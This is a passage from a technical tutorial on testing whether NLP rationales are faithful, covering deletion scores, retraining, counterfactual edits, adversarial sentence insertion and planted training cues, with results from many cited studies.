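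Running the selector again on the shortened document tests the whole system, showing what a user would have seen if the biography had never contained the sentence. The selector will probably choose the other marriage sentence, and the answer will stay the same. But a selector that encodes labels can produce the same result. If a positive review loses its opening sentence, the selector can still detect that the review is positive and pick another sentence to signal this. The score is low in both cases, so the tester should read what the selector chose the second time.

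In Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence model, choosing and predicting are a single step, so the two versions of the test are identical.

### Shortened documents are unfamiliar inputs

The training data for a model trained on whole biographies includes few, if any, single-sentence ones. The model's confidence on a single sentence might drop because the evidence is missing or because the input is unlike its training data.

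Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version of the objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, the probability clearly fell because someone removed part of the text. Their own objection is that people who hear that a sentence was important expect to learn something about what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and on design choices.

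Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, one replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the outputs. The training data for this task never included a mask token on its own, so the data did not determine the model's output for one. But every importance score for this model depends on that output.

Deleting whole sentences leaves grammatical text, so the problem should be milder than with single words. But the shortened document may still be unusually brief, or begin with a pronoun like "Her" with no earlier mention of the person. Researchers have tried three remedies, and each changes what the test measures.

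### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019. The tester deletes the supposedly important parts from every training and test document, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Retraining makes the shortened test documents similar to the model's training data.

Redundancy is a problem here too. Suppose every biography gives the number of marriages twice. After the tester deletes the top-ranked sentence from each, the new model learns to use the duplicate, and its accuracy hardly changes. The explanation then looks wrong even if the original model relied on the deleted sentence. Recursive ROAR, a later version, ranks the remaining text again after each round of deletion, so the next round removes the duplicate.

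Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list the remaining drawbacks. Repeated training takes a lot of computation. The procedure leaks the correct label, presumably because the pattern of deletions can differ between labels. Most importantly, the test measures a new model instead of the one to be explained.

ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining text contains enough information to learn the task. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations together, so a user can't rely on it to decide whether to trust a particular sentence shown as an explanation.

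### Training with deletions from the start

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing the model for deletions. In half of each training batch, they draw a rate between 0% and 100% for each text and mask that share of its words at random. They leave the other half intact so that the model also learns to handle complete texts. They then run a statistical test for signs that the masked test inputs are out of distribution for the model. To score an explanation, they mask the words it ranks as most important in steps, for example 10% at a time, and rank the remaining words again after each step. The explanation passes if accuracy falls further than with random masking.

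During training, the developer would drop whole sentences at random and keep the label. Sometimes both marriage sentences would be missing from a biography whose label is still "supported". From many such cases, the model learns how often claims of this kind are true when the evidence is absent. A probability of 0.50 after deletion then means that the model can't determine from the remaining sentences whether the claim is true.

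Hase and colleagues also trained their models on an extra copy of each text that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed. It also changed the explanation scores considerably. The FEVER figures are in percentage points.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with deletions | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with deletions |
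|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 17.8 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| LIME | 33.9 | 22.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Parallel local search | 37.7 | 24.1 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Parallel local search starts from ten random selections and keeps any change that improves the score, so its good results are unsurprising.

LIME's comprehensiveness fell by about a third. Hase and colleagues take such drops as a sign that unfamiliar inputs inflate the scores of ordinary models, because these inputs make it easier to find a deletion that pushes the confidence to an extreme. Another explanation is that training with deletions changed the model itself. Such training rewards a model for using whatever evidence is left, and a model that uses several sources of evidence depends less on any one of them.

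This remedy tests the right model only if the developer deploys the model trained with deletions. It doesn't work for a model that someone else has already trained.

### Replacing sentences instead of cutting them

A tester who can't retrain the model can still choose how to remove the text. Hase and colleagues removed random words from short texts in five ways and used the model's remaining accuracy as a sign of how closely the altered texts resembled its training data. Hiding the words from the attention mechanism and replacing them with the mask token worked best for ordinary models. With BERT on SST, replacing words with vectors of zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using the mask token. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, deleting the words and closing the gaps gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than hiding them.

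The most elaborate method had a language model suggest words for the gaps and averaged the predictions over its suggestions. This was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, so natural-looking text did not solve the problem.

These rankings may not hold for other data, since deletion worked better than masking in Carton and colleagues' MultiRC experiment. A tester should try at least two ways of removing sentences and check that they lead to the same conclusion.

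One can replace a sentence such as "Crawford married four times" with one of similar length that is irrelevant to the claim, which preserves the document's length and the other sentences' positions. Using "She married twice" from another biography would measure how the model reacts to contrary evidence. Even with an irrelevant substitute, the score reflects the effect of swapping one sentence for another rather than removing it, so it is safer to average over several substitutes.

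### Raising the scores without a better explanation

A model can also treat shortened documents differently on purpose. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that raises both scores while leaving the model's predictions and explanations on complete texts essentially unchanged. They first trained a detector to recognize whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper then does the following:

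- For a complete text, it returns the original model's output.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the original label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In the Crawford example, the wrapper would change sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10 and comprehensiveness from 0.10 to 0.90, the best possible values when the full text gives a probability of 0.90.

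On Movies, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. It also raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the unmodified model, even though random words explain nothing. Sufficiency improved much less, because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the rationale.

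The wrapper is a deliberate trick, and Hsia and colleagues do not show that ordinary models behave this way. They tested it by deleting words, which leaves obviously broken text, and missing sentences should be harder to detect. Comparing the rationale with random deletions of equal length on the same model gives some protection. If the detector reacts to any gap, random deletions will also score highly, and the rationale's advantage will shrink.

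### Training a model on the scores

Chan and colleagues' method, UNIREX, makes the two scores part of the training objective. To the usual loss it adds the penalties

max( L_full − L_removed, −h ) + h

max( L_rationale − L_full, −h ) + h

where each L is the model's prediction loss for the correct label on the full text, on the text without the rationale, or on the rationale alone. The developer sets the margin h. The penalty for comprehensiveness disappears once the loss without the rationale exceeds the loss on the full text by h. The penalty for sufficiency disappears once the rationale alone gives a loss that is lower than the full text's by h. Chan and colleagues can also train a separate network to choose the words, but this uses gold rationales.

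An experiment on SST shows why the results are hard to interpret. The model was trained to depend on words from several sources, including random ones.

| Source of the rationale | Trained on the scores? | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Random words | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| Words that annotators marked | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
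| Words that annotators did not mark | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |

After training, randomly chosen words scored higher on comprehensiveness than words selected by integrated gradients did on the ordinary model. Words that annotators had not marked scored about as high as those they had marked.

The training may have made the model depend on the chosen words, as Chan and colleagues intend. The rationale would then be faithful because the model changed to fit it. But the model may instead have learned to become less confident whenever words are missing, which would raise comprehensiveness for any rationale. The random and unmarked words have worse sufficiency, which fits this second explanation but could also mean that those words carry little information about the label.

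A developer who trains on these scores therefore needs other evidence of faithfulness. Leaving one score out of training does not provide that evidence, because the omitted score may get worse. In a version that also used gold rationales, training on comprehensiveness alone gave scores of 0.350 and 0.310, while training on both gave 0.302 and 0.113.

### Comparing scores between models

Edin and colleagues use toy models to show that two models can have score ranges that don't overlap. Explanations of the model that needs one sentence from each pair can only score between 0.325 and 0.6, while explanations of the model that needs both can only score between 0.65 and 0.925, so the worst explanation of the second model scores higher than the best explanation of the first. For real models on a single dataset, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another.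 Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared models by such scores.

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and document:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The best explanation then gets a comprehensiveness of 1 for either toy model. For a single model and document, rescaling never changes which of two explanations scores higher. It can change averages over many documents, and Edin and colleagues report that it can change which models appear most faithful.

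A 15-sentence document has about 1.3 trillion deletion orders, but they pass through only 32,768 different shortened documents, so one can compute the exact limits by storing the model's output for each shortened document. Edin and colleagues use a faster approximation, a beam search. With a beam of five, it needs at most 540 model calls per limit for a document of this length. Normalizing doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the limits also come from shortened documents.

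### What sufficiency predicts

If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, rationales with good scores should also be good training material. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on four models of 110 to 160 million parameters, using six datasets with human-marked words. They trained each model to put more attention on the marked words and checked whether its predictions improved. They also trained models to identify the marked words.

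Sufficiency had no clear relation to how well a model could identify the marked words. It also did not reliably predict where the attention training would help. That training improved average results in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model.

Unexpectedly, texts with the highest sufficiency values, where predictions from the marked words alone were worst, tended to have more correct predictions than texts with the lowest values. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the effect of the surrounding text more than the strength of the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact".

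This pattern is partly an artifact of calculating the scores from the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted label. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the model, given the full text, assigns the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, which makes its prediction right. A score of −0.6 is possible only if that probability is at most 0.4, which makes the prediction wrong in a two-label task. The ERASER formula uses the predicted label, so it avoids this problem.

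Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, tried using sufficiency to filter extra training examples. The task was to identify the primary site of a cancer from a pathology report, with 69 possible sites, and the extra examples were passages that specialists had highlighted. Keeping only the passages with good sufficiency raised one model's F1 from 0.571 to 0.580 or 0.586, depending on the threshold, and changed another's from 0.617 to 0.610 or 0.620. Adding the same number of ordinary reports worked better, with F1 scores of 0.611 and 0.625.

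Chrysostomou and Aletras found that scoring methods with better sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reliably give more accurate classifiers with FRESH, which trains a new classifier on the selected words. They had expected a connection, but across 18 combinations of training and test data, only four correlations were statistically significant.

None of these studies tested whole sentences that a model had learned to select. They do suggest that a good sufficiency score alone is weak evidence that a rationale will be useful for training.

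### Scores on new kinds of text

Chrysostomou and Aletras also applied classifiers to text from other sources. The explanations' faithfulness scores often rose, although the researchers had expected them to fall. The table shows comprehensiveness for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The explanation method DeepLift compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input.

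| Test data | Classifier F1 | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The increase was just as large for random words, so the classifier had become more sensitive to any deletion and DeepLift's advantage over random words had not changed. In some cases, a method had no advantage over random words at all. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27 and attention weights only 0.22. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 0.51, so the test still separated a good method from a poor one. Chrysostomou and Aletras advise using a method on new text only if it beats the random baseline there.

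For select-then-predict models, they measured accuracy instead. The difference from a full-text model was not significant in 9 of 12 transfers to new data for Bastings and colleagues' model, and in 5 of 12 for FRESH with the better scoring methods. Some losses were large, though. When trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, Bastings and colleagues' model had an F1 of 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model. The length of its rationales can also change. When trained on IMDB, it kept 1.9% of the words on IMDB but 16.8% on SST, so a random baseline has to match the length of each rationale separately.

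A model can also score well without predicting correctly, because a rationale can be faithful to a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues took a UNIREX model trained on film reviews and tested it on hate-speech detection, a task it had never learned. Its F1 was about 10, yet its comprehensiveness was 0.167 and its sufficiency 0.115. But a model trained to depend on random words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.150 on the same data, so only sufficiency, which was 0.297 for that model, clearly separates the two.

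### A procedure for sentence rationales

The following procedure needs only the model's probabilities:

1. Run the model on the full document and record the predicted label and its probability. Keep following that label even if the prediction changes later. Never delete the query, but run the model once on the query alone.
2. Run the model on the rationale alone, and on the document without it. Record the probability and whether the predicted label changes.
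3. Repeat step 2 with at least 20 random selections from outside the rationale. Each should have the same number of sentences as the rationale and about the same number of words.
4. If the explanation method ranks the sentences, repeat the test for the top one, two and three sentences and for the top half of the document. Percentages such as 1% or 5% are less than one sentence in a typical FEVER document.
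5. If the rationale has duplicates, delete them along with it and report this as a separate result.
6. If the model did not learn from shortened documents, repeat the test with neutral substitute sentences.

In the Crawford example, suppose that deleting a random sentence lowers the probability of "supported" by 0.02 on average, and that the model assigns "supported" a probability of 0.52 when given only a random sentence.

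| Test | Rationale | Random sentence | Advantage of the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when only this sentence is left (sufficiency) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Drop when this sentence is missing (comprehensiveness) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Does the label change when this sentence is missing? | No | No | – |

The sentence is far more informative than a random one, but deleting both marriage sentences shows why the model does not need it.

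Changes in probability and changes in label should both be reported, because either can mislead on its own. A fall from 0.90 to 0.55 is large but leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is tiny but reverses it. For very confident models, the log-odds are also worth reporting, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the probability by only 0.009 but cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1.

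Reports of test-set averages should also give the results for each deletion size and the share of predicted labels that changed. An average comprehensiveness of 0.10 could result from the model's confidence falling slightly on every document, or from it falling by 0.90 on one document in nine and staying the same on the rest.

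## Testing by changing the text and by planting known evidence

A model can display a sentence as its rationale and still answer from the query alone. FEVER claims that contain "did not" are usually false, and a model that has learned this can answer "refuted" whatever the document contains. Deletion tests have trouble detecting this, because sufficiency looks perfect and low comprehensiveness could also come from duplicate evidence.

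Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* that deleting a sentence can make it look irrelevant even when it decides the answer. Suppose two film reviews are identical except that one ends "I loved it" and the other "I hated it". A classifier labels the first positive and the second negative, and gives the last sentence as its reason both times. Deleting that sentence makes the reviews identical, so the classifier has to give them the same label. If that label is positive, the last sentence appears to have mattered in the second review but not in the first. Yet swapping the two endings would reverse both labels, so a tester can learn more by changing the evidence than by removing it.

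### Keeping the query and varying the evidence

The check that takes the least work is to train a model on the queries alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT on the original three-label FEVER in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. The model was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) uses only the labels "supported" and "refuted", and reports 79.1% for a model that reads the claim alone and 92.2% for one that also reads the evidence.

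Most of the clues come from how annotators wrote the false claims. They often negated true claims, so 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training data are in refuted claims. World knowledge seems to contribute less. Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only network, which scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones.

These figures describe the dataset. They show that a shortcut exists, but a particular model may or may not take it. To find out, Schuster and colleagues kept each claim and changed the evidence so that the right answer flipped. For the Joan Crawford claim, the method gives four pairs:

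| | Evidence: "Crawford married four times" | Evidence: "Crawford married twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: four marriages | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: two marriages | Refuted | Supported |

Schuster and colleagues expanded 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER by hand into sets of four, which gave 956 pairs in total. Each set combines two claims with the same two evidence passages, so that each claim is supported by one passage and refuted by the other. A model that ignores the evidence gives the same answer both times it sees a claim, so it gets exactly half the pairs right. Three models trained on FEVER scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary claims, but only between 55.9% and 58.7% on these pairs.

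Glockner and colleagues ran their one-sentence model on 717 of these pairs, leaving out the 239 originals from the full set of 956. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 65.1, compared with 90.1 on ordinary FEVER. Full-document BERT scored 64.5, and training with gold rationales raised the one-sentence model's score only to 67.8. A model that used only the claim, and had classified every original correctly, would be right on just a third of the 717 pairs. A score around 65 therefore suggests that the model uses the evidence for some claims and relies on the claim's wording for others.

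The one-sentence model rarely selected the query-only candidate during this test, so it almost always displayed a sentence. Every candidate includes the claim, so a telltale phrase in the claim can raise the model's confidence regardless of the sentence paired with it. Glockner and colleagues found a sign of this on ordinary FEVER, where many sentences that the label-only model did not select scored close to the highest in the dataset. After training with gold rationales, most unselected sentences scored close to the lowest. Duplicate evidence can also produce high scores, so a tester can distinguish the two explanations by pairing the claim with sentences from an unrelated article. If the scores stay high, the claim is responsible.

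Results should be separated by label, because an unchanged prediction means different things for "true" and "false". If the model still predicts "true" after the marked evidence is removed, it did not need that evidence. But predicting "false" can be reasonable when the document contains no support for the answer. When Glockner and colleagues removed the gold sentences from MultiRC, BERT could still reject most false answers.

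Even a model that needs the selected sentence may use little of its meaning. When the question asked what kind of energy position creates and the candidate answer was "potential", the label-only model selected a sentence about something that "has the potential to move". To test how well such word matching works, Glockner and colleagues built a simple rule that gives each sentence one point for every content word it shares with the candidate answer and 0.4 points for every one it shares with the question. The rule selects the sentence with the most points, and a basic classifier predicts the label from that sentence's two counts of shared words.

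The word-matching rule's F1 on the whole test set was 58.1, about ten points below full-document BERT. The rule scored 69.7 on the 2,314 of 4,848 examples that three one-sentence models all answered correctly. On the 641 that none of them answered correctly, it scored 28.8 and BERT scored 11.8. Word matching can therefore also answer many of the questions that these models can answer.

### Editing the selected sentence

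A more direct test changes the fact in the displayed sentence and checks whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model labels the Crawford claim "supported" and displays "Crawford married four times." The biography has another sentence about her marriages, so editing only the displayed sentence would make the document contradict itself. The table shows a set of edits that avoids this problem.

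| Edit | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the predictor only the claim and "Crawford married twice" | Refuted | The model answers from the claim or from memory |
| Change both marriage sentences in the document to describe two marriages | Refuted | The same, or the selector missed the changed evidence |
| Change "married" to "wed" in the displayed sentence | Supported | The model depends on particular words |
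| Replace both marriage sentences with "Crawford moved house four times" | Much lower confidence in "supported" | The model matches numbers |
| Move her last public appearance from 1974 to 1964 | Supported | An unselected sentence affects the answer |

The number-matching edit is needed because a network that only compares the numbers in the claim and the sentence gets a perfect score on the symmetric test. With a select-then-predict model, the tester should also record whether the selection changed. If editing the date of her public appearance changes the answer, the selector may have picked a different sentence, which is a different fault from a leak into the predictor.

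The size of the edits matters. Ge and colleagues score an explanation by dividing validity by proximity. Validity is the share of inputs whose label changes after an edit to the selected features, and proximity is the average size of the edit. An explanation therefore scores well if small changes to the selected features often reverse the label. A program can try every alternative value of a feature such as a person's age group, but not every alternative to a sentence, and an unrestricted edit can make any sentence look important. Rewriting the sentence about Crawford's public appearance as "Crawford married only twice" might well change the answer, but it would not show that the original sentence mattered. Edits should therefore change a name, a number or a negation and keep the topic. The tester should make the same kind of edit to unselected sentences and compare how often the label changes.

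For fact-checking, Wikipedia's revision history supplies realistic edits. Annotators for *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. Where possible, expert annotators wrote two opposing claims for each such revision. *CREST* (2023) generates edits automatically by blanking out the words of a rationale and having a language model fill the gaps to suit a different label. Someone still has to check that the edit changed the right answer, because if it didn't, a model that keeps its answer may be correct.

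Large language models complicate the test because they can detect the edit. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates in retrieved passages, in a quarter of cases a 14-billion-parameter model reported the altered date, gave the date from its memory and disputed the source. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so once, and smaller ones never did. Such answers show that the model used both the passage and its memory, so they should be classified separately.

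Human judges find these cases hard to settle. Three annotators classified 120 of the larger model's answers by source, and their majority label matched the automatic one 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label gave the passage as the source, while the annotators chose the model's memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had repeated the altered passage while objecting to it.

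### Inserting a misleading sentence

Another option is to leave the evidence alone and add a sentence that should make no difference. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tried three kinds of insertion:

- **Random words** from the dataset's vocabulary, which form no sentence at all.
- **A random Wikipedia sentence**, which is grammatical but almost certainly irrelevant.
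- **An adversarial sentence**, which resembles the query but leaves the right answer unchanged. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to her biography.

The first two kinds lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The table gives the results for the adversarial sentences on the three datasets where models select whole sentences. Each figure is the average of the scores with the sentence inserted at the start and at the end. The figures are accuracies for FEVER and MultiRC, and F1 scores for SQuAD, which asks for a phrase from a paragraph. SPECTRA is a select-then-predict model that picks sentences within a fixed budget, without random sampling.

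| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Information bottleneck | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Full text, with gold rationales | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Information bottleneck, with gold rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

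Chen and colleagues report that scores often dropped by less than 10% for select-then-predict models and by 11% to 27% for full-text models. Their summary includes two datasets for word selection, and the sentence-level results are less uniform. The select-then-predict models trained on labels alone lost less than the full-text model on every dataset, but they started with lower scores. After the attack, all the models were within about a point of each other on MultiRC, and the full-text model still had the highest score on SQuAD. Only the information bottleneck on FEVER scored clearly higher than the full-text model after the attack.

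A model that ignores the document should also show only a small drop, since an inserted sentence can't mislead it. The insertion test therefore means little unless the same model is also tested on the query alone.

For models that select sentences, the capture rate is the share of documents in which the inserted sentence ends up in the rationale. When the adversarial sentence came first in a FEVER document, the label-only bottleneck selected it 56% of the time. This is more often than chance, because the bottleneck keeps 40% of the sentences and a random selection would therefore include the inserted one about 40% of the time.

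| What the rationale contained | Share of FEVER documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold sentence, without the inserted one | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| Inserted sentence, without a gold one | 22% | 73.6% |

The inserted sentence clearly reduced accuracy when it reached the predictor. When the predictor received neither that sentence nor the marked evidence, it was still right more than three quarters of the time, about as often as a model that reads only the claim.

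Training with gold rationales made the selectors easier to fool. The capture rate rose from 56% to 88% on FEVER and from 36% to 59% on MultiRC, and the losses on all three datasets were larger by 3 to 10 points. The supervised selectors found more of the gold sentences, so measuring overlap with human annotation would not have revealed this weakness. They may have learned to look for text that resembles the query, which the adversarial sentence is designed to do.

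The position of the adversarial sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, placing it at the start cut the bottleneck's F1 from 77.1 to 40.9, while placing it at the end cut F1 only to 72.1. A test that always uses the same position can therefore give a misleading result. The selectors also kept 70% of the sentences on SQuAD, so they could not keep much text from the predictor.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training document and penalizing the selector for choosing them. This requires no human annotation. On FEVER, the label-only bottleneck's capture rate fell from 56% to 9%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%.

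A selector that picks the inserted sentence has chosen badly, but the rationale is still faithful if that sentence misled the predictor. A changed answer with an unchanged selection would count against faithfulness, because it would suggest that information from the unselected text is leaking to the predictor.

The same approach works for citations. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated Wallat and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. They added four words from the model's answer to a passage that the model had not cited for those words. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The citation moved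 to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the added words, and it completely changed one of their conclusions. When they altered a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it. But they had selected passages that were already cited, so all of the unaltered runs cited them too, and the high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

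### Planting the reason in the training data

All these tests start from a trained model whose predictions depend on unknown features of the text, but a developer can instead train a model to rely on a known cue and check whether the rationale reveals it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) does this by assigning every training text a random label, so that nothing in the original text predicts the label, and then adding a cue that does. A model that scores far above chance on new texts must be using the cue.

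*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) keeps the real task instead and adds synthetic examples, equal to 20% of the original data, in which an invented word determines the label. To confirm that a model has learned this shortcut, the paper tests it on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label. The model must be almost perfect on these texts, and a model trained on the unaltered data must do no better than chance. The models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the unaltered data scored 50%.

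Both papers plant words, but the procedure adapts easily to sentences:

1. Give each training review a random label. Insert "The cinema had red seats" at a random place in the positive reviews and "The cinema had blue seats" in the negative ones.
2. As a decoy, insert "The lobby had a red carpet" or "The lobby had a blue carpet" into every review, choosing the color at random.
3. Train the model and confirm that it is almost perfect on new reviews made in the same way. Without this, the test can't begin.
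4. Count how often the rationale includes the sentence about the seats, and how often it includes the decoy. Report the two labels separately.
5. Compare both counts with random selection. In a review of 37 original sentences plus these two, picking one sentence at random finds the seats 2.6% of the time.

A select-then-predict model succeeds if it nearly always selects the seat sentence and selects the carpet sentence no more often than other irrelevant sentences. If its predictions are almost perfect but it leaves out the seat sentence, its selector must have read the color and passed the answer on by label encoding or through a leak. If a post hoc method leaves out the seat sentence, it has usually failed to find the reason for the prediction.

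Each label needs separate counts because a model can use the absence of a cue. It might check only for red seats and predict "negative" when it finds none, in which case no sentence in a negative review would be the reason for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues warn that tests that overlook this possibility can reject correct explanations.

They applied their version to the select-then-predict models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings, Aziz and Titov. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Both models were over 97% accurate and selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. Attention weights in a separate model did much worse, giving articles 8.6% of the attention when they made up 7.9% of the words and were the only words that predicted the label.

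In the harder decoy version, Zhou and colleagues made the articles in one half of each review depend on the label and chose those in the other half at random. The models remained over 97% accurate, and their rationales consisted almost entirely of articles. But the rationales often included uninformative articles and left out some informative ones, especially in Lei and colleagues' design, which trains with REINFORCE. A reader would conclude that both halves mattered, although only one could help the predictor.

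### How far success with planted evidence carries over

A method that finds one kind of planted cue may miss another. Bastings and colleagues compared three kinds: an invented word that determines the label by itself, a word that affects the label only if another special word is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top on IMDB film reviews, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Gradient times input multiplies each word's gradient by the word's vector.

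| Method and model | Single word | Word that needs another | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient size, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A method that works for a single planted word may fail for a pair, and a method that works on one network can fail on another. A similarly harder test for sentences would make the color of the seats predict the label only if the review also contains "It was raining that night". A model that reads each sentence in isolation can't learn this cue, so it would fail the accuracy check, which comes before any examination of its rationales.

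A planted sentence predicts the label perfectly and nothing else does, while a natural cue is usually weaker and competes with real evidence, so there may be no single correct answer about how much each contributed. The tester also knows what the planted cue is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that the methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a misleading cue that the model was not using. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown cues.

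A planted-sentence test cannot detect the natural shortcut in FEVER, because phrases such as "did not" are in the claim and the selector chooses only from the document. A system could find every planted sentence and still rely on the claim without the rationale showing it. A failure with planted evidence is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses an obvious cue that the model certainly uses, there is little reason to trust it on real documents, whereas a success supports the method only for similar cues and models.

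### Faithful rationales for bad reasons

A rationale can pass every test of faithfulness and still show that the model relies on the wrong evidence. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a beer's rating for smell. Beers that smell good usually taste good, so a sentence about taste may predict the rating as well as one about smell. Training a selector only for accuracy doesn't favor the sentence about smell. If the selector picks the one about taste and the predictor uses it, the rationale is faithful but a poor reason for a smell rating.

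Their remedy is to divide the training data into groups, called environments, in which the misleading link varies in strength. One predictor reads only the selected text. Another also knows which environment the text came from. The selector minimizes

L₁ + λ h(L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ is the loss of the predictor that reads only the text, L₂ is the loss of the predictor that also knows the environment, h is an increasing function, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If smell determines the rating in the same way everywhere, a sentence about smell makes the environment irrelevant and the two losses are equal. If taste predicts the smell rating well in one environment and badly in another, knowing the environment helps, and the selector pays a penalty for choosing taste.

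Chang and colleagues planted a comma or a full stop at the start of IMDB reviews. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but 10% or 30% of the time in the test data. Lei and colleagues' design selected the planted mark in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. The invariant version never selected it and was 87.1% accurate. On real beer reviews, with 20-word rationales, the invariant version raised agreement with human annotators from an F1 of 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance and from 21.6 to 48.0 for mouthfeel.

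The method needs environments that differ in the strength of the misleading link. If the punctuation had matched the label 80% of the time in both halves, information about the half would not have improved the second predictor's accuracy, and the selector would have received no penalty for choosing the mark. Someone also has to choose the environments. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues grouped the training data by how closely the ratings for different aspects were correlated.

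The invariant model is a better classifier than the design it replaced, but its rationales are not more faithful. When the older model showed a comma as its rationale and relied on it, a developer reading that rationale would have learned what was wrong. Training a selector to show more sensible text without changing what the predictor uses would have hidden the fault.

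## Checking the tests and reporting the result

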